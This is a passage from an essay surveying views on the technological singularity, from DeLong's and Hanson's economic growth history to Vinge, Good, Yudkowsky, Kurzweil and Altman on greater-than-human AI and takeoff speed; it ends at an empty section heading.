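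Income changed just as much. According to The Overshoot's *"Slouching Towards Utopia" and "The Long 20th Century"*, a review of DeLong's 2022 history, average living standards grew by 0.005 percent a year from the invention of agriculture until about 1870. Ten thousand years at that rate would raise them by about 65 percent. The San Francisco Fed's *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?* reports that output per worker in the United States grew by about 1.6 percent a year after the American Civil War, which doubles it every 44 years. Living standards and output per worker are different measures, but the gap between the two growth rates is far too wide for that to explain. In *Modern Growth was a Factor of at Least Sixteen*, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey estimates that real income per head in Britain has risen at least sixteenfold since 1700 or 1800.

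DeLong's figures also suggest a threshold. He estimates the growth of technology by adding half the growth rate of population to the growth rate of average income, because when more people share the same land and resources, technology must improve just to keep incomes level. In an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress (Ep. 172)* (2022), he put the growth of technology at about 1.7 percent a year worldwide from 1870 to 1913, four times the rate of the century before. At the earlier rate, population growth of about 0.85 percent a year would be enough to keep average income from rising. At the later rate, population would have to grow by 3.4 percent a year, and the world's population has never grown nearly that fast. Technological progress thus became too fast for population growth to cancel its gains, which is a difference in kind even though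 no single invention or year marks the change.

DeLong's singularity was also hard to see at the time. He thinks that John Stuart Mill, writing in the 1870s, almost a century after it began, had some reason to doubt that working-class wages had risen at all since 1800.

The singularity that this view describes is still incomplete. HumanProgress reports that farming employed 44 percent of the world's workers in 1991 and 28 percent in 2018. In 2013 DeLong wrote that only a tenth of people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000. If the singularity was over by 1918, that was true only in a few rich places. Elsewhere it came later and with plenty of warning, because people could look at Britain or Japan and see roughly what was coming.

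### Bisson's mother and the flattening curve

The American science-fiction writer Terry Bisson told much the same story through his mother's life in an editorial for the magazine *Postscripts*. As a child, she lived in a small Kentucky town thirty miles from the nearest city. The trip there took a night by steamboat, and people made it once a year. She then saw the changes arrive one by one: the singer Caruso on a record, an uncle's voice on the telephone, President Roosevelt on the radio, a Ford that brought the city within an hour, television, and a three-hour flight to her son's wedding in New York.

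Near the end of her life, her mind often wandered and she became a little girl again. One night Bisson drove her along the bypass around her town, past the neon signs, with Elvis on the radio. When his car phone rang, she sat up, delighted, and asked, "What happened here?"

The woman in Bisson's story is about as close as a real person could come to Tim Urban's visitor from 1750, and she didn't die of shock. While she remembered the years in between, she simply got used to each new thing as it came. After she lost her memory of those years, the bypass astonished her. Bisson said of the singularity, "We missed it." This story is a single anecdote from a professional storyteller, but it makes it easy to believe that someone could live through an enormous change and hardly notice it as a single event.

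Shalizi also thought the singularity was finished. In his account, the curve of change began 500 years ago with printing and the European discovery of the Americas, steepened slowly until the 1850s, shot upward around 1900, and has since begun to level off into an S. He regarded the Boeing 777 as a refinement of the DC-3 airliner, and the iPod as one of the wind-up record player. People today, he wrote, will die in the world they were born into, the reverse of what the Harvard Crimson's reviewer of Clarke had expected in the early 1960s. The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, backed Shalizi and added, without giving a metric, that innovation over the past half-century had been slower "by any reasonable metric" than in any earlier fifty-year period since the late eighteenth century.

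Bisson didn't say what his curve measures. If it measures output, DeLong disagrees that it has levelled off, except perhaps for a slowdown after 2006. DeLong says recent change feels smaller because some changes can happen only once, such as when a society stops losing half its babies before the age of five or stops going hungry for hours each day. Later growth of the same size meets less urgent needs. This seems a better account of what Bisson noticed, because it explains why life changed less after his mother's time without supposing that technology had no room left to improve.

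Bisson's view requires technology to have run out of room to advance, since otherwise the curve might steepen again. He thought computers would not steepen it because they "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". Yet in 1996, before Bisson wrote, a program by the computer scientist William McCune had proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since the 1930s, and in 2026 AI systems produced proofs millions of lines long. Nobody could have told the machines these proofs, because nobody knew them. If the proofs don't count as new because they were implicit in the questions, axioms and programs that people supplied, then no human mathematician has ever told anyone anything new either. The proofs remove Bisson's reason for expecting the curve to stay flat, though they don't bear on his other claim, that computation is not consciousness.

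### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, offers a different reason to doubt that steady growth means acceleration is over. On his account, history consists of a few very long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) took DeLong's estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce), substituted newer figures for prehistoric populations, and fitted curves to two million years of data. He published a popular version, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum ten years later.

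| Mode of growth | Doubling time in the popular article | Doubling time in the 1998 model Hanson prefers | When the mode began to dominate in that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | About 900 years | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | About 15 years | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The two figures for industry differ because 15 years describes recent growth, while 6.3 years is the model's estimate for growth once the new mode has fully replaced the old one.

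A new growth mode can begin as a small part of the old economy. Suppose an old sector produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while a new sector produces 1 unit and doubles every 15. At first the whole economy grows at a rate that would double it in about 850 years. That doubling time falls to 330 years after 75 years, 31 after 150, and under 16 after 225. The economy's growth accelerates even though each sector grows at a constant rate. Hanson found a possible real case in science, where the number of journals had been doubling about every 15 years since 1750. The world economy took around a century to double in 1750.

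The actual industrial revolution was slower than this example, so Hanson combined the modes with a more flexible formula:

product = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is simple addition. A larger a gives a sharper switch, and an a close to zero gives a very slow one. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. In Hanson's explanation, farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming in return. With his fitted values, the formula gives a doubling time for the world economy of about 125 years in 1720, 53 in 1820, 23 in 1920 and 12.5 in 2020, so no one could point to a year in that series when the singularity took place.

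Hanson still calls these changes sudden singularities because each took much less time than the old economy needed to double. The switch to industry took a few centuries, while the farming economy took 900 years to double. Judging speed by the pace of the previous era is reasonable for an economist looking at two million years, but it means a "sudden" change can take more than ten generations.

If the pattern held again, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and Hanson writes that the world economy would then double in between a week and a month. That range fits the 6.3-year doubling time, while a 15-year doubling time would give three weeks to three months. World product doubled about nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so by that comparison the next switch is overdue. A comparison with animal brains, which doubled in size sixteen times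 before humans appeared, suggests the switch will come by around 2075. Hanson thinks only something that replaces human labour could cause so large a jump, since wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, but machines would not need to be cleverer than people to do this.

Hanson is not very confident in this forecast. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and on his blog he complained that the printed opening of the article was bolder than his draft. Caution is wise because the forecast extrapolates from two transitions, and the figures for hunting depend on only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC. According to a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, almost nobody in this literature, including Hanson, systematically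 tests how well the curves fit. Hanson did check what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. World product grew 37-fold over the next century, while his preferred formula predicted 22-fold growth and a plain sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold. His formula also implies that growth should have risen from about 3.7 percent a year in 1950 to 5.1 percent in 2003, but in his article he describes growth over those years as relatively steady.

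Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out a rival reading of the same history, in which the modern speed-up comes from continuous acceleration instead of a new growth mode. People usually model this possibility with a hyperbolic curve.

Hanson's account only partly supports the gradual view. He holds that most innovations, including writing and computers, occur within a growth mode and don't change its growth rate, so progress in general does not produce a singularity. A very few innovations have changed the rate, but they did so over centuries and without any superior mind, so a singularity in Hanson's sense doesn't require a transcendent event.

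### Whether institutions count for or against

The industrial revolution doesn't meet the mathematical definition of a singularity, since nothing went to infinity. It also doesn't meet Vinge's requirement of greater-than-human intelligence, unless a market counts as a mind, and Shalizi says a market isn't intelligent in the way people are. It fits Vinge's looser 2005 idea of a singularity as a place where a regularity breaks down much better, because it broke one that nearly everyone had lived by.

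The engineer Masoud Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that history contains no true singularities, only "phase transitions" that were rapid but governable. The paper considers seven candidates: writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492), the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. In each case, Makrehchi says, societies eventually absorbed the shock through new norms and institutions. The industrial revolution came in waves, and politics and scarce resources limited it.

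Whether a change proves governable can depend on whose institutions one considers. Labour law and public health in Britain are fair examples of institutions absorbing a shock. The Aztec and Inca states, however, did not absorb the shock of the Columbian Exchange, and the institutions that eventually governed the result belonged mostly to their conquerors.

Makrehchi and Shalizi also draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. For Makrehchi, the growth of regulators, standards and government departments shows that people kept control, so there was no singularity. Shalizi treats modern bureaucracies as one of the strange new things that the singularity created. Makrehchi's wording supports Shalizi's view, because if *new* institutions had to govern the change, the old ones presumably could not. The industrial revolution qualifies as a singularity if the term means that earlier ways of understanding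 and managing human affairs stop working, but not if it means that nothing can ever replace them.

Under one of the tests Makrehchi suggests for whether AI is following the older pattern, continuity prevails if labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, and a singularity becomes more likely if change overwhelms them within months. But the industrial revolution fits neither description well, because it strained all three for decades.

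In *Singularity or Aberration?* (2013), the international relations scholars Musgrave and Nexon suggest that the nineteenth century may have been either a singularity that permanently changed how politics, culture and economics relate to one another, or an aberration that temporarily moved the centre of power to Western Europe and its offshoots. The aberration reading fits empires fairly well, but it fits farm work and income badly, since both have kept changing in the same direction while Asia has grown richer.

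The industrial revolution never put human affairs permanently beyond explanation. The Chicago farmers could not explain how the grading system cheated them, but the historian William Cronon later could, in terms that any of them would have understood.

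## The view that a singularity requires greater-than-human intelligence

Vernor Vinge did not count the industrial revolution as a singularity. In notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he distinguished the coming singularity from the rise of both farming and industry because "the intelligence of the top players" would afterwards be beyond us. Steam engines and grain markets changed people's daily work, but humans remained the most intelligent creatures, and engineers could still explain how a steam engine worked.

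### Vinge's argument

Vinge's 1993 essay relies on the idea, which he mostly takes for granted, that progress goes only as fast as somebody can think of changes and try them out. Natural selection works through living animals, so testing a change takes generations. People can test an idea in their heads, such as whether a branch will hold them, and reject a bad one without acting on it. Vinge thought this let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

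If progress depends on minds, then minds greater than human would make it much faster. They could also work on improving minds, so they would probably create still greater ones, in less time. Vinge listed four possible routes to the first greater-than-human mind: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that together with its users amounts to such an intelligence, a link between person and computer so close that the person counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvements to the brain.

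Vinge relied on precedent to judge the size of the change. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, now in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he said the closest analogy was the rise of humans within the animal kingdom. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion might be a better one. Many complicated new kinds of animal emerged in that period, roughly 500 million years ago, and Vinge expected a similar variety of new minds. Both precedents support the claim that a new kind of creature can change the pace of everything else, but they are poor guides to how long its arrival takes, because each stretched over millions of years.

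Vinge distinguished two kinds of greater-than-human intelligence. A weakly superhuman mind would be like a person's but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. A strongly superhuman mind would think better as well as faster. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

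Vinge's case needs both weak and strong superhumanity. Weak superhumanity might be enough to make progress much faster, but it would probably not put the world beyond human understanding, because minds like ours that only think faster could explain themselves to anyone willing to listen. Vinge needs strong superhumanity for a gap like the one between people and goldfish, and his evidence for that is mainly the comparison with animals. A reader could therefore accept that superhuman machines would speed up progress and still doubt that the result would be incomprehensible.

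In 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by this in 2003, 2008 and 2010.

### A glut of technical riches

Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind, and added, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

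Vinge cited the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who argued in his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* that the arts and sciences were running out of fundamentally new things to do, and that people who grew up in comfort would lose the drive to look for them. They would live well, and history would more or less stop. Vinge noted that Stent himself said the creation of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset this forecast.

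Vinge's own version of the golden age was more about engineering. Computer hardware would improve until people could no longer manage the complexity of designing the next generation. Its performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving people with very powerful machines that they could not improve. In 2003 notes for a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he said he had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, which is that people might have all the hardware they needed but lack the software to organise it into anything superhuman.

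He expressed this worry as a half-joking law: the effectiveness of the best possible software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed benefit, so a second thousandfold improvement would add only as much as the first, and customers might stop paying for it. According to Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), some programmers would be relieved to finally have time to do things right, but mostly programmers would have to choose between digging through old code and reinventing it.

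Terry Bisson's flattened curve describes much the same future, except that Bisson thought the singularity had already happened and Vinge would have said it never had. The glut helps to explain why Vinge insisted on greater-than-human intelligence. A world with impressive technology but no new minds eventually becomes stable and easy to predict, whereas he used "singularity" to mean a change that makes the future hard to predict.

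The weak point in Vinge's argument is the claim that people would never absorb the riches of technology. He assumed that people left to themselves would run into a limit on complexity, but they have often got round such limits by dividing up the work. They can build a Boeing 747, for example, even though no single person fully understands it. Steady progress might continue for centuries without either greater-than-human intelligence or a golden age. The levelling off also did not arrive on his schedule. In 2010 he observed that the fastest computers had reached petaflop speeds, or a million billion operations a second, and that hardware still seemed to be on track. This is evidence against the glut, but it does not show that a singularity would happen instead.

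### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Vinge took the idea of a runaway from I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good's 1965 argument has the following steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
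4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow mostly from the definition. There is also a decent case for at least one round of improvement. The first ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who designed it, so it should be able to design something better than itself, unless people found its design by luck or had already reached the limit of what is possible.

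Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", and most of the dispute is about this claim. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the key assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If instead the first round brought a 10 percent gain and each later round brought half the percentage gain of the one before, intelligence would level off at about 21 percent above the starting point.

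Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who interviewed Vinge in 1995, raised another doubt in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). He pointed out that a chimpanzee is hundreds of times smarter than an ant and still can't make a mind smarter than its own. He distinguished minds that can only imagine another intelligence, minds that can build an equal, and minds that can build one smart enough to build a smarter one in turn. Kelly thought people might be wrong to assume that they have the third kind. Good's argument partly avoids this doubt, because a machine that was no better than people at designing machines would not meet his definition of ultraintelligent. The remaining doubt is whether people can build an ultraintelligent machine at all. Good expected one before the end of the twentieth century, which was too optimistic.

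### Why the crossing might be sudden

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on how long each round of machine design takes, although the word "explosion" suggests speed. The steps work equally well if a round takes an afternoon or thirty years, so anyone who expects a sudden crossing to greater-than-human intelligence needs further evidence.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that the singularity would probably come faster than any technical revolution so far. He thought it might surprise even the researchers responsible, whom he imagined protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He returned to this idea in a 2008 article, and Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes the main passage. Vinge imagined a research group trying variations on a general theory until one experiment "finally gets things right" and the result transforms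 the world in a matter of hours. He based this partly on malicious software, such as the Slammer worm, and partly on early humans, who could bring about change orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

The Slammer worm spread across the internet in January 2003. At first the number of infected computers doubled about every eight and a half seconds, and the worm reached most of the machines it could infect within about ten minutes. Software can therefore spread around the world before anyone has time to respond. But Slammer was a finished program of only 376 bytes, it used a flaw that tens of thousands of computers already had, and it did not improve as it spread. Its speed is not evidence of how long people would need to write a superhuman program, or of whether that program would improve once it was running.

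Vinge's comparison with early humans has a similar gap, because it covers how fast humans changed things once they existed but not the millions of years evolution took to produce them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew another inference from human evolution in *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post from a long debate with Robin Hanson. Humans share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees, yet only humans build cities, so fairly small changes in brain design seem to have produced large gains in ability. Yudkowsky thought this hinted at a critical threshold in general intelligence, as in "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". If he is right, AI researchers could add one part after another with little gain, then see a surprisingly large jump in capability after adding one more.

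He called this only a light suggestion. The human and chimpanzee lines separated long enough ago for much complex change to accumulate, so many gears could together account for the difference between them.

In 2013 Yudkowsky added that better brains had apparently not become drastically harder to find as evolution went on, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as much evolution as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. (In a footnote he called this "incredibly oversimplified".) He also pointed out that farming, science and computers all brought large gains, but people have never been able to use those gains to improve their own brains, for example by making their neurons faster. An AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and software, so he expected its progress to be much steeper than humanity's.

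Unused resources might make the change more abrupt. Yudkowsky thought that computers had become very fast while people still didn't know how to make them think, and that finding the right method could therefore cause a sudden change. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* lists such "overhangs" and the chimpanzee comparison as his reasons for expecting a hard takeoff.

The posts by Hanson and Yudkowsky date from late 2008, and the two debated again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky's 2013 report includes a sketch of the opposing view, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that it was fair. According to the sketch, no single AI is likely to matter much beside an economy of more than seven billion people. The first AIs would be expensive and would do a small part of the world's thinking. As they got cheaper they would do more of it, and economic growth would speed up continuously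 until the world economy doubled in somewhere between a month and a year. Both men therefore expected change at an extraordinary pace, and a large part of their disagreement was about whether it would start inside one machine or across the whole economy. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano has since taken over the gradualist side, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.)

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is better evidence that an intelligence threshold exists than that crossing it brings sudden change. People with brains much like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. An observer a hundred thousand years ago would have seen little difference between the two species beyond humans' better spears. Most of the powers that now separate us from chimpanzees came later, from knowledge that people passed on and added to.

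Yudkowsky could reply that a machine can copy in minutes what people took thousands of years to learn, and doesn't have to wait for a new generation to grow up. That is plausible, but it relies on facts about computers, so the history of human evolution no longer provides much of the support for his view. The reply also leaves out the years before such a machine exists. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that people would do all the early work on an AI, possibly for many years, and that even a very intelligent AI would depend for a time on the human economy to build its parts.

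### A threshold without suddenness

Vinge thought a sudden crossing likely, but he did not require a singularity to be sudden. In the 2003 notes he described a hard takeoff as taking "just a few hundred hours" and a soft one as taking decades, perhaps more than a century. He shortened both estimates two years later. A transition of more than a century would be about as long as the industrial revolution, which Brad DeLong dates from 1776 to 1914. Vinge would still have called it a singularity if it ended with greater-than-human intelligence.

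In his 1993 essay, Vinge described the essence of the singularity in two ways, first as superhumanity and later as "the intellectual runaway". The first could happen without the second, since people might build one superhuman machine that couldn't improve on itself. In later statements he favoured the first description. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described the essential change as "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans", and left the pace open.

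Other people use the word "singularity" only for runaway growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company that made the Palm handheld computers, expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly quickly. He denied that there would be a singularity because he saw no reason to expect runaway growth. Under Vinge's 2005 wording, building such machines would itself be a singularity. The two men disagreed about what would happen after that, but they also used the word differently.

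Vinge even described a gradual route to superhumanity called intelligence amplification, which means using technology to make people more intelligent rather than building an intelligence from scratch. He thought this route was probably much easier, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He counted every improvement in how people find and share information as, "in some sense", a gain over natural intelligence. He wrote that this work was already under way, and that in most cases it was "not even recognized by its developers for what it is".

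His examples were modest: teams of people and chess programs, office networks that make a group more effective than its members, and displays that let a person's intuition guide a difficult mathematical search. He thought the internet might bring about the singularity before anything else did. When he reread Good's 1965 paper, he found that Good had also suggested a partnership between people and machines as an intermediate stage, and had proposed the chess teams.

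The 2008 article set out five scenarios, which Vinge expected to occur in some combination. They differ considerably in how easily people could tell that the singularity had happened.

| Scenario | What becomes superhuman | How it might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | A computer | Possibly within hours, after one successful experiment |
| Intelligence amplification | People working closely with computers | Through better and better interfaces |
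| Biomedical | People with improved brains | In much the same way as amplification, perhaps with drugs for the intellect |
| Internet | Humanity with its networks and databases | Perhaps with no explicit evidence, so that people could argue about whether it had happened |
| "Digital Gaia" | The world's networked microprocessors | In a way that is harder to deny, because the everyday world would become so strange |

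Intelligence amplification might also be hard for the people undergoing it to notice. In 2010 Vinge reported that many enthusiasts found it a comforting path, because the singularity might seem as easy to navigate as past technological revolutions to people who were getting smarter themselves. But he thought extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded".

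Gradual progress makes it harder to say when intelligence has become greater than human. In 1993 Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the highest possible score on any written intelligence test. By that measure, the person and workstation together already outperformed nearly every unaided human, but Vinge did not think the singularity had happened. In 2005 he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If a whole society counts as a greater mind, then greater-than-human intelligence emerged long ago, and the markets and bureaucracies Cosma Shalizi describes may qualify too.

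Vinge's best reply is probably to ask whether an ordinary person could learn to follow what the greater mind was doing. The PhD of 1993 could explain her results to a colleague over lunch. If amplified people one day couldn't explain theirs to anyone unamplified, however much time they had, they would be past the threshold, though perhaps nobody could say when they passed it. Similarly, learning to read greatly changes a child's position, even though parents can rarely name the day it happened.

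### "Transcendent" and the Rapture

A writer can believe in a change in kind without believing that it happens at one identifiable moment, because transcending a limit means going beyond it, which can take any amount of time. The word "transcendent" can still make the threshold sound like a miracle. Vinge used a version of it in 1993, when he admitted that he would be more comfortable viewing "these transcendental events" from a thousand years away instead of twenty. Ray Kurzweil gave his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* the subtitle *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had already published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Vinge cited both books as examples of a soft takeoff.

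Critics often compare the singularity to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that when Jesus returns, he will lift the faithful to heaven without their having to die. The similarities Kelly listed were repaired bodies, minds full of eternal wisdom, and a date in the near future. In the IEEE Spectrum report, the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "the rapture for nerds" and a religious vision rather than a scientific one.

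Vinge had heard the comparison to religion from journalists and friends. In 2010 he answered that many different religious analogies are possible because technology now touches the deepest questions about mind. The Digital Gaia scenario, for example, is more like animism, in which ordinary objects have spirits, than like an apocalypse. This answer concedes the likeness to religion, and Vinge was in a weak position to deny it, since he ended his 1993 essay by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson that God is mind that has outgrown our comprehension.

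The comparison with religion is a good reason to be suspicious of some forecasts. People who don't want to die have a motive to believe that rescue will come within their lifetimes. In Kurzweil's version, as Kelly describes it, people only have to stay alive until about 2040. The religious story may also explain why so many people imagine the singularity as a single moment that divides history in two, though Good's argument doesn't require one.

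A motive for believing something isn't evidence that it is false. In 1935, a warning that one bomb would soon destroy a city would have sounded like the story of Sodom, but it would have come true within ten years. People's hopes likewise don't settle whether machines can design better machines. Vinge's version of the singularity also offers little comfort, since he listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought it might not be the scariest one. Immortality is a separate claim, as Kelly recognised in writing that superintelligence alone might not be enough to overcome death.

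Kelly and Horgan both had other arguments that deserve more attention than the comparison. Horgan argued that neuroscientists didn't know how a brain makes a mind, or even what code its cells use. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to copy a mind into a computer, but much less of one for Good, whose machine doesn't have to work like a brain. The AI systems that produced enormous proofs in 2026 did so even though no one had deciphered the brain's code.

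### Whether there is a level to cross

The more serious objection is that "greater than human" assumes a single scale of intelligence, with humans at one point on it. Intelligence is a collection of abilities, and machines have not acquired them in the order that people do. Calculators were better than everyone at arithmetic decades before any program could hold a conversation. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* argued that machines were already better than people in many domains, and that there would never be a point at which machine intelligence "suddenly" arises.

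The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in the IEEE Spectrum report that a true artificial general intelligence would need a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. Software met the language standard while robots still struggled to tie shoelaces, so machines had reached a child's level in some abilities but not in others.

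Vinge knew that progress was uneven, and in the same report he described it with an image borrowed from Hanson. The tasks that only people can do were once a continent, and machines are a rising sea that had reduced it to an archipelago by the end of the twentieth century. Vinge suggested that much of the debate is about whether there are any tasks that machines will never be able to do.

A threshold for greater-than-human intelligence could exist even without a single scale of intelligence. In 2010 Vinge described creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A machine that is better at everything comes out ahead however one weighs arithmetic against tact. The threshold is then the moment when machines surpass humans at the last remaining ability. This definition is clear, but the moment itself might be an anticlimax, since machines would already have been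 better at everything else the day before.

The crossing that matters could also come much earlier, before machines outdo people at everything. Humans took over the planet even though dogs have a much better sense of smell. Good defined his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, but his argument relies on only one of them, the design of machines. A machine that was brilliant at this but worse than people at some other activities could still start an intelligence explosion. Uneven abilities therefore don't defeat Good's argument, but they do mean that it requires less than all-round superiority. Vinge's claim that people could not understand the resulting world would need further support, because people who are outdone at engineering may still be able to follow an explanation.

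The last kind of work that machines master can matter most. Suppose that designing a better machine takes people fifty weeks, ten for each of five kinds of work done one after another. Once machines master one kind, they do it a thousand times faster than people.

| Kinds of work that machines have mastered | Time to produce one new design |
|---|---|
| None | 50 weeks |
| One | About 40 weeks |
| Two | About 30 weeks |
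| Three | About 20 weeks |
| Four | About 10 weeks |
| Five | About 8 hours |

Each step saves the same ten weeks, and an observer would see machines gaining one skill after another. But the last step raises the pace from about five designs a year to about a thousand, because until then the one task machines couldn't do limited the speed of the whole process. In this example, uneven ability delays the threshold and makes it sharper, even though the machines' abilities improve gradually.

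The result depends on whether machines can speed up the work in the last ten weeks. If those weeks are spent waiting for a factory to make the chips, machines smarter than any human will still produce about five designs a year.

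## The view that a singularity arrives step by step

Vernor Vinge equated the singularity with the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, who probably did more than anyone else to popularise the word after him, expects machines to reach human level in about 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California website, quotes his predictions that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by the earlier date and that people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by the later one, by merging with machines. On this view, progress continues for years after human-level AI before it amounts to a singularity.

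### How Kurzweil chose 2045

Kurzweil observes that the computing power a dollar buys has grown exponentially since about 1900, through several generations of machinery from mechanical calculators to chips. He thinks the growth rate itself is also slowly rising. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used this trend to estimate when the singularity would arrive.

1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10^16 calculations a second, so ten billion brains do about 10^26.
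2. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 calculations a second.
3. The world will be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times as much.
4. So the machine intelligence that people add in a single year will be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, though his projected growth curve does not change that year. By his figures, the machines built each year would match all human brains combined in the early 2030s, but he thought this too small an expansion of intelligence to count as the singularity. He instead chose a multiple of a billion, and a different choice would move the date. If capacity doubled every six months, for example, a multiple of a million would arrive about five years before a billion, and a trillion about five years after.

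The date is arbitrary, like the age of majority. Nobody grows up overnight at eighteen, but the law has to set some age, and a child of six is still really different from an adult of thirty. In the Fortune report *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity as "an unmistakable break". That reading doesn't fit the book well. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would still be finite in 2045, and that the change would look like a rupture only from today's perspective.

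A bigger problem is that the calculation equates total operations per second with intelligence. Vinge's worry about missing software applies here, because step 4 assumes that people will know how to turn the hardware into a mind. Kurzweil argued for that assumption separately, and his forecast for 2029 looks much less eccentric in 2026 than it did in 2005. His record is a weaker reason to trust him than it may seem, because he scored his own past predictions at 86 percent in 2010, and some independent estimates were much lower.

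### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman's June 2025 essay, which gives no formula and no multiple to reach, argues partly from how people get used to new abilities. People are amazed that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. They are amazed that it can make a medical diagnosis, and then they ask when the cures are coming. Altman writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", the least that anyone will accept.

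He also describes progress as an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He asks readers to compare how a prediction of something close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what the next five years were actually like, which they presumably remember as a series of product launches.

People might fail to notice a singularity because they get used to things, but that isn't evidence that one is happening, since people also got used to automatic doors. Altman needs the three self-reinforcing loops he describes in the middle of the essay as evidence.

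| Loop | How it feeds itself | Altman's view of it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI helps people to do AI research, which produces better AI | Under way, in a "larval" form |
| Money | AI earns money, which pays for more data centres to run AI | Under way |
| Robots | Robots mine, drive and run factories that make more robots, chips and data centres | Not far off, once people have built the first million or so in the ordinary way |

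As Fortune (2025) pointed out, the research loop Altman described involves researchers using AI to build better AI. He himself distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code without help. He said some scientists already reported being two or three times as productive as before. For the future, he gave figures of a decade of research in a year (a tenfold speed-up) or in a month (120-fold). He didn't explain how the speed-up would grow from threefold to 120-fold.

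Robin Hanson objected even to the lower figure, asking why scientists' wages have not doubled or tripled if their output has. Salaries depend on contracts and bargaining and can lag productivity by years, which weakens his objection. His question does highlight that Altman relied on scientists' own reports of their productivity.

The essay gives two pictures of the 2030s that are hard to reconcile. In one, change is gradual, will probably feel "impressive but manageable" to live through, and amounts to "something big" only when people look back after a few decades. In the other, people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. If the loops work as Altman hopes, the second picture is more likely, and it isn't clear why people would find that pace manageable.

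### A smooth approach and a mild outcome

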